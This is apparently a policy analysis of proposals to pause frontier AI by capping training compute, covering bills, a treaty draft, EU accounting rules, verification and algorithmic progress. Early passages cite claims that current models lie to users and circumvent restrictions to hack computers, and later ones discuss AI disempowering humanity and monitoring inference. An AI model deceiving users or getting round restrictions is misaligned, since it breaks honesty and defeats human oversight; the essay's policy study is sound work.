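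One proposal defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Including AI that only matches human performance sets a low bar, because "superintelligence" normally means something well beyond human ability. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet the definition.

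The bill goes further by forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

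Schlangen objects that this would outlaw models already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Deception is arguably an even broader category, since Scher and colleagues write that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It may spare a program that reads X-rays, but that doesn't answer the objection about leading chatbots.

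A supporter could reply that today's leading models ought to be covered. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. But covering existing models goes much further than a training pause, which leaves them in use.

The list also makes it harder for companies to plan new models, because a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will have one of the traits. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Since prison terms can reach 20 years, a cautious company might decide against runs that a compute limit would clearly allow. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. A shorter bill would still need to define that term, which the existing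 bill uses only once and doesn't define.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But inspectors only need to establish how much compute a run used, not whether a particular model meets that definition, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

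### Limits that halt training

Scher and colleagues set three thresholds. They forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, forbid further training of older models above 10²³, and require approval and monitoring for other runs above 10²². They describe these numbers as guesses that need more study.

They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is a little below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They did not expect models trained below the limit with the methods of that time to be dangerous. They also wanted a margin for better training methods, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP some years later would be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. They judged that a limit set too high could do far more damage than one set too low.

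That last argument would support a limit of 10²³ or 10²² FLOP just as well. Enforcement is part of the reason not to go that low. By their calculation, 16 H100s, the largest group that could stay outside monitored facilities, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at a realistic but optimistic speed, so a secret project of that size would be possible but impractical. With a ban at 10²², someone could break the law with the same chips in about a week, and inspectors would have to search for clusters they might never find.

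The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop anyone from improving them with large amounts of further training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, and the training compute estimates for the two models differ by roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that this step was well above the limit. The rule would therefore have stopped R1, one of the best-known improvements of 2025, even if V3 itself was legal.

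Above 10²² FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data for approval. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and Scher and colleagues think that hobbyists would not reach the threshold by accident. Inspectors monitoring these runs would also see whether training methods were improving despite the ban.

Earlier treaties also used numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which was easier to apply than a ban on "large" tests. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to fleet limits so low that they had to scrap dozens of major warships. The AI draft is less strict in one respect, because it lets owners keep models above the limit.

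PauseAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times higher than that of Scher and colleagues. PauseAI chose a number to represent GPT-4, while Scher and colleagues started from what they thought would be safe. PauseAI's threshold would work as a ban on larger runs for now, because the group requires a safety guarantee that nobody can yet give.

### Thresholds that only create duties

The European Union's AI Act also uses the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, but to trigger duties, not to limit training. The European Commission can change the number without full approval from the European Parliament, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues.

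American rules have mostly used 10²⁶ operations. That was the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number to define frontier models. Both laws require the larger developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither forbids training above the threshold.

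Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, is stricter. It would require federal testing of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that don't comply. Even so, the threshold only determines who has to take part in the testing programme and doesn't limit the size of training runs.

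A compute threshold can also help define which companies a slowdown applies to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a California bill from December 2026 that covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These companies could use only a set share of their compute for that research, and for a time after changing a model, they couldn't use it to automate the research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. But it wouldn't pause training, because a company could still do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within its share.

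A compute threshold amounts to a pause only if a developer that fulfils every duty is still forbidden to train above it. The EU's law and SB 53 both allow such training, so the EU's threshold doesn't show that Europe has accepted a pause, and SB 53 doesn't ban frontier AI. The EU's law is also weak evidence that a ban should start at 10²⁵, because legislators chose that number to select models for closer attention. A duty to report can reasonably cover many harmless models, since including them adds little burden.

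### Which past runs each limit would forbid

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so estimates for 2025 are the best available guide to how strict each limit would be. The table uses the counts and estimates for individual models given above. Its largest limit is the highest figure among the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares.

| FLOP | Used to halt runs | Used to create duties | Known runs above it |
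|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | None of these proposals | Scher and colleagues (approval and monitoring) | All those listed below, and many smaller models |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues, for further training of older models | None of these proposals | Probably the step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, for new models | None of these proposals | 50 to 100 models by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B |
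| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, unless safety is guaranteed | EU AI Act; California's SB 27 as part of its test for companies | About 30 models as of 2025, probably including GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ | None of these proposals | 2023 US order (revoked), SB 53, RAISE Act, Hawley's bill | Probably the largest runs of 2025 |
| 10²⁷ | The highest limit in *How to Catch a GPU* | None of these proposals | None publicly confirmed |

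The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger still. Scher and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If the largest run of 2025 only just passed 10²⁶ FLOP and growth continued at that rate, the largest of 2026 would be about 4 or 5 × 10²⁶. This is a low estimate, because the 2025 run may have been well above 10²⁶. A ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP may therefore not have stopped any yet, but it probably would within a year or two.

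A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would stop companies from repeating runs that their competitors have already finished. The companies with the strongest models would keep them, and a new company could not train an equally strong model the same way. It would have to rent access to an existing model or build on one with public weights, and the treaty draft would limit how much further it could train that model.

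## Counting the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate a run's training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, accept either method. Both involve only multiplication. Most disputes would be about which operations to count, and a definition that gives only a number of FLOP doesn't specify them.

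### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the chips run the model forwards to get a prediction, then work backwards through it to find how each parameter should change. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. The backward pass costs about four, because it involves two calculations of that size: one carries the error back through the model, and the other works out the adjustment to each parameter. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

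training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because some models use only part of themselves for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission gives a version of the formula that uses total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Anyone using that version to define a pause would need to specify "active" parameters, meaning those used for each token.

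The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the others in a long text. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be larger for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

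### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no information about the model:

training FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves during training. It is typically 20% to 60% for language models, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a calculation of this kind. They say that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which runs need approval. At the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, a week of 604,800 seconds gives:

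16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × 604,800 ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than half of the figure in the draft. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip do twice as many operations a second. The week's total is then 9.6 × 10²¹, and a few more hours bring it to 10²². The same chips could produce quite different totals in a week:

| Number format | 20% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
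|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| 8-bit | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²² |

A definition therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The European Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation presumably counts as more than one. Erben and colleagues favour equal counting because a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

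### Allowing for error

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both figures and combine them. They recommend the geometric mean in the body of the study but the harmonic mean, which is lower, in the annex. The choice could decide whether a run is legal. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP and the two estimates were 7.2 × 10²³ and 1.44 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean would be just over the limit, at 1.02 × 10²⁴, and the harmonic mean just under it, at 9.6 × 10²³.

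The European Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, so a company that reported 8 × 10²³ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁴ without misreporting. Under the AI Act this isn't serious, since the worst result is a late notification. A pause would be safer if it required planned runs to stay under the limit even when the estimate is wrong by the full margin. The Commission also expects developers to estimate compute before pre-training starts and to keep monitoring the total if the estimate is below the threshold. A pause would need both duties, plus an order to stop the run before it reaches the limit.

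### Reinforcement learning

A drafter has to decide whether reinforcement learning counts towards the limit and, if so, whether to include the compute used to generate the answers that the model learns from.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends that regulators focus on pre-training. This left out little compute at the time. Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. But DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training, and the 2025 study, which Heim also co-authored, counts reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

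Generating answers can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the adjustments to parameters would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They therefore count generation when the output depends on the model's current state, as AlphaGo Zero's moves did. The European Commission also counts generation, under a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it exempts the training of a separate "reward model" that scores the answers.

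Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train a model and 3 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, under a limit of 10²⁴. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the company discards half of the tokens the model generates, it generates two for each one it trains on, so generation takes four of every ten FLOP used for reinforcement learning, or 1.2 × 10²³.

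| Clause in the definition | Compute that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All stages count | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Over |
| Only adjustments to parameters count | 9.8 × 10²³ | Under |
| Only pre-training counts | 8 × 10²³ | Under |
| Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ | Over |

The working definition of a training run covers everything from the start to the finished model, so it forbids this one. The treaty draft is less clear. Scher and colleagues define post-training as a run that comes after pre-training and forbid any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, which would rule out the reinforcement learning regardless of the total. But they explain in their notes that this limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. On that reading, the new model faces only the limit of 10²⁴, and the draft needs one more sentence to settle whether its two stages count as one run.

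Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. They argue that a small undercount rarely matters because compute thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Under a ban it could matter a good deal, since a company whose tracked operations came to exactly 10²⁴ FLOP could have used nearly 1.25 × 10²⁴.

### Synthetic data and distillation

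Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. In a related method, distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student benefits from compute used earlier on a different model, and anyone drafting a threshold has to decide how much of that compute to add to the student's total.

The recitals of the AI Act list synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The European Commission applies this to synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Generating public synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

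Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that this fits poorly with the recitals. They compare such data to a data set written by people, and they don't want to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. They also doubt that anyone could do the accounting. The well-known data set UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their training compute.

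For distillation, neither the Commission nor the study counts the compute used to train the teacher model toward the student model's total. The study does count the compute used to run the teacher during the student's training, if that use is specific to the student.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute is reasonable in a reporting law, where the teacher was probably subject to the same duties. In a pause, it would favour companies that trained a very large model before the halt, since they could keep using it to teach new models that stay under the limit. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would be too strict, because any student of a teacher trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, however small the student. A drafter could instead count the compute used to generate the teacher's data for the student, whether or not the data is public. That would also remove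 the incentive to publish a data set just to keep it out of the total.

### Further training of an existing model

Existing rules mostly add the compute used in later training to that of the original run. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run onwards, so compute for anything its developer does to it later counts toward the same total. SB 53 similarly includes the compute used for later modifications.

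If a pause copied this approach, it would forbid almost any change to the leading models. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train before the halt is already over a limit of 10²⁴, so even a few hours of training to fix a safety problem would violate it. The treaty draft avoids this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP that counts only the new training. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a separate category for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which applied if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

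The rules differ more when another company does the further training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high bar that most companies adapting a model won't meet.

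A rule that exempts companies adding less than a third of a model's original training compute wouldn't work in a pause. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²³. The second company would be exempt, even though the model's total is now 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would exceed a threshold of 10²⁴. The count has to include all the compute used to train the model, whichever company used it. Developers would therefore have to disclose the training compute of any new model that they let others modify.

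### Failed and experimental runs

Before a large run, developers usually try out ideas in smaller ones, and some large runs fail. The European Commission doesn't count the compute from these smaller and failed runs toward the final model's total if they helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". It also leaves out tests that don't improve the model, such as safety evaluations. Erben and colleagues would also leave out discarded experiments, which they see as adding to general knowledge rather than to one model.

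*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) takes the opposite view. Its first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, on the grounds that leaving out discarded work creates loopholes. The paper also points out that the Frontier Model Forum, whose earlier guide to measuring compute, the *Issue Brief*, Erben and colleagues build on, represents large technology companies.

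Whether to count experiments depends on the aim of the pause. If the aim is to prevent very capable models from existing, a combined total of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not make ten discarded models of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each any more dangerous. If the aim is to slow research, the experiments matter a great deal, but a cap on a company's total research compute would work better than a limit on single runs.

A failed run can break the limit by itself. The Commission excludes failed work from a successful model's total, which makes sense in a law about models that companies put on the market. But a company that abandoned a run at 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still have done what a pause forbids, and would have had the model for a while. The definition should say that every run counts on its own, whatever the developer does with the result. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues comes close, since its definition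 of a training run includes large searches for the best training settings, provided that the searches update parameters.

### Runs split over sites or periods

The location of the chips does not affect the number of operations. The European Commission's formula covers all the hardware a developer uses, and if the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. A model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP in spring and another 6 × 10²³ in autumn therefore has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴, even if the second part ran in a different data centre.

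The end of a run is harder to define. Erben and colleagues expect some developers to move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without a clear start or finish. A developer could then get around a per-run limit by calling each update a new run. The Commission counts a single total for each model, which solves this problem for models begun after a pause starts. For older models with an allowance for further training, the definition must specify whether the allowance applies to each update or to all updates combined. Read literally, the treaty draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for "any post-training run" would allow successive runs, each up to that limit.

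Developers can also train several models separately and combine their parameters into one. The European Commission adds up the compute of all the parts. For some combinations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, because joining models may not create new abilities. In their example, ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP together rather than 10²⁶. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way and that regulators might have to change the rule, though they had no evidence of anyone doing so. They were writing about a law that only imposes duties on developers. A ban gives developers a much stronger reason to hide compute, so the Commission's method is the better starting point for a pause.

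### Checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones

A regulator can check a declared figure by comparing the two methods of counting. Erben and colleagues think this is highly feasible under the AI Act, which already lets the Commission request the necessary documents. A regulator could also make its own estimate from the electricity the run used. But all these figures may come from the developer, and a developer that falsified them consistently would pass the check. Honest estimates can also differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That would be too loose for a pause with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since estimates of 5 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP fall on opposite sides of the limit but differ only eightfold.

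Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, because their billing and performance records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records usually give only an upper bound on a training run's compute, since the customer may have used some of the chips for something else. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and a developer that spread its work over several providers would be harder to track. The EU would also have trouble getting access to the records, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

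Finding undeclared runs is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. Public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and power use could help fill the register. Such monitoring is practical partly because few organisations have enough chips for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A pause at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to cover clusters a tenth the size, which are much more common.

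They also propose that the regulator investigate any model that performs much better on tests than its declared compute would suggest. But their own evidence includes an experiment in which researchers raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. An honest developer with good training data could therefore be mistaken for a cheat, so an unusual score is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a violation.

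Employees may know about a hidden training run that no outside record shows, so a 2025 paper recommends secure reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. Chips that log their own activity could in principle catch both false declarations and hidden runs, but the paper reports that the technology was not yet available. It predicts that without new laws or international agreements, regulators will have only a limited ability to verify training compute comprehensively.

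## Dealing with progress that continues below the limit

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP caps how much compute a training run may use, but not how good the resulting model can be. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so the best model they could legally train would improve every year of a pause. Critics therefore argue that halting large runs does not halt AI progress, and many supporters of a pause agree.

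*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end, and assumes that it limits AI by capping the compute used to train a model. Finke writes that this method "will not pause AI development", even with a limit below what companies commonly use, because training data and algorithms will go on improving. He describes his method as similar to that of Scher and colleagues, but their draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. His claim therefore applies to a ceiling on training compute alone, which is all that the working definition requires, and not to their whole agreement. He also uses "pause" to mean a stop to progress, so someone who calls the ceiling itself a pause could accept everything he says about its effects.

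### What keeps improving

Algorithmic progress, or improvement in training methods, requires experiments, but many of the important ones have been small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer, the design underlying today's leading language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 25,000 times higher. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model.

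Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under rules much tighter than a training pause. He tried capping a project's total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and separately capping its hardware at eight H100 chips. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations required more compute than he counted, and he could not include secret work at companies such as OpenAI. But researchers who were short of compute would have wasted less of it.

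Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of compute to develop, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett suggests that caps at that level might then slow algorithmic progress. But he counts all the experiments in a project together, while a training pause limits each run separately, so a team could spend 10²⁴ FLOP on a hundred small runs without breaking the rule.

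Companies could also improve their data during a pause by filtering it better or paying experts to write more. They could also use more compute to run finished models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a separate source of progress. A company that had planned a huge training run might have a lot of idle chips to use for this.

The most worrying case is AI that does AI research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that models able to automate this research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which a training pause would not restrict. The research organisation Forethought calls the possible result a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the best objection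 to this scenario is that a shortage of compute might hold progress back. A limit on single runs would do little to create such a shortage, because a company could keep as many chips as it liked and use them for smaller experiments.

### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Suppose that methods improve by a factor *g* each year, so that a developer needs only 1/*g* as much compute as a year earlier to train an equally capable model. After *t* years, a run at a fixed limit *L* is worth as much as a larger run would have been on the day the pause began:

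value of a run at the limit = L × gᵗ

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* = 3 each year, a run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent after one year to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the limit was set, and after two years to a run of 9 × 10²⁴. To hold capability at the limit constant, regulators would have to divide the limit by *g* every year. After four years it would be 10²⁴ ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

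The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study that put the doubling time of efficiency at about eight months. Later estimates vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute, gives a median of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. In 2026, Barnett put the range of published estimates at 3 to 60.

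| *g* | Value of a 10²⁴ run after two years | After four years | Limit that would hold capability constant after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²² |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The median of 10 is the most recent single figure, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind it as "quite unreliable", because few pairs of models are suitable for comparison. Models released close together are a particular problem, since a fivefold saving over one month would work out at 5¹², or roughly 240 million-fold, over a year. The last row of the table is included to show the range, and a rate of 60 is unlikely to continue for four years.

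The choice between *g* = 3 and *g* = 10 already makes a large difference. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used about a hundred times as much compute as Scher and colleagues' limit allows. If that limit had taken effect in 2025, developers could have legally matched that year's best model after about two years with *g* = 10, or a little over four with *g* = 3.

Algorithmic progress might be slower under a pause than it has been historically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so some of what looked like steady improvement in methods came from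 applying them at a larger scale. Under a fixed limit, runs would stop growing and that part of the gain would shrink. However, this evidence is extrapolated from smaller experiments and covers only pre-training.

AI systems that speed up research would instead raise the rate, and most of the data behind these estimates comes from before AI did much to speed up research. A drafter can't know which effect will be stronger. It would be reasonable to plan for a rate of 3, check what happens if it is 10, and avoid any rule that works only if the rate is known.

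Better methods also increase the number of people who can reach a given level of capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Normally the richest companies stay ahead by using the same improvements in much larger runs. A pause would stop them from training new models this way, so more and more developers would catch up with them at the limit.

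### Lowering the limit

The simplest response is to lower the limit as methods improve. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A treaty could also set the reductions in advance, for example by dividing the limit by three every year. This would let companies plan and avoid a new negotiation for each reduction.

But a fixed schedule assumes a value for *g*. If the schedule assumes 3 and the true rate is 10, the limit after four years is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, but a run of that size is equivalent to one of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of the pause, more than a hundred times what the schedule intended to allow. If the schedule assumes 10 and the true rate is 3, the limit falls to 10²⁰ FLOP, and a run at the limit is equivalent to less than 1% of what was allowed at the start, so the pause stops a lot of harmless work. Regulators could instead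 adjust the limit in response to test results, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. For a different set of rules, Lifland and colleagues suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government track models on a single index of capability and include some private tests, which developers would find harder to train for. The same index could show when a compute limit had become too loose, though only after someone had trained a model that revealed the problem.

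Lower limits are also harder to enforce. If the limit were 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the 16 H100s that the treaty draft leaves unmonitored could complete a forbidden run in about nine days. If it were 10²⁰ FLOP, one H100 would need little more than a day. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP takes just over four years to fall to 10²² if *g* = 3, and two years if *g* = 10.

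Much of the burden of lowering the limit would fall on university researchers and small companies. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP barely affects them, but 10²² is within reach of a well-equipped laboratory, and 10²⁰ is only two and a half times what the original Transformer experiments used. A pause that at first applied to a few rich companies would gradually extend to the whole field. Exempting narrow models, such as medical image classifiers, would spare some of this work, but someone would have to check that each exempt run was what the developer said it was.

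### Restricting research

Regulators could lower the limit more gradually if methods improved more slowly. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. An example of the latter is research on distributed training, which spreads one large run over many small clusters. Each cluster could be legal by itself, and inspectors might never notice that they were working together.

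Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. The arithmetic is roughly consistent with this. In a six-month pause, a run at the limit gains a factor of 1.7 if *g* is 3, or 3.2 if it is 10, and a drafter could allow for either by setting a lower limit at the start. Over five years, the factors are 243 and 100,000. A short pause can therefore do without research restrictions, the most controversial clause in the treaty draft, but a long one probably can't.

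Enforcement would rely more on monitoring people than machines. Barnett describes a system in which officials track AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work. He thinks this might be manageable because relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. However, researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and a state might not let inspectors into its classified programmes. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

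Compute limits could not replace this kind of monitoring. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed no more than eight H100s, few enough to escape monitoring under the treaty draft. He concludes that governments would probably have to combine compute caps with other tools, such as legal rules, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This reply would harm open research more than the others would. AI researchers normally publish their methods so that anyone can test and use them, and a method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital or a university as well as a company that wants to build superintelligence. A restriction would have to stop some of that work before anyone knew how it would be used. It would also make the pause harder to manage, because outsiders estimate *g* largely from published papers and openly documented models. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions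 to be narrow, and they admit that their agreement as a whole would give up useful AI capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a race that could end in human extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely has much less reason to accept them.

### Monitoring inference

Neither lowering the compute limit nor banning research affects how people use existing models. A company could use thousands of copies of its best model to develop new training methods. It could also let one copy compute for so long that it reached a level of ability nobody had tested.

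In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden activities, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. He would require monitoring only once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, and governments would then have to extend the checks to small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could prove to other countries that every copy was gone. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

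Inference that needs a lot of compute is easier to deal with. If a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a long time on thousands of chips, it has to run in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching under the draft treaty.

Checking for forbidden activities could expose customers' private conversations and companies' trade secrets, unless inspectors found a way to recognise the activity without reading the content. Approving models one by one would be less intrusive but would hurt open research more. Academics often download a model with public weights, modify it and run it on their own machines, including for safety research. Under an approval system they might need permission for each new version.

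### Capping the compute used for research

These replies all keep the limit on training runs and add something to it. The AI Futures Project has instead focused on rules for how companies do research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland and colleagues, gives the example of a company that must use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and another 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

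The group's later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is simpler. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities, including compute used for training runs, experiments, data preparation and the AI agents that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

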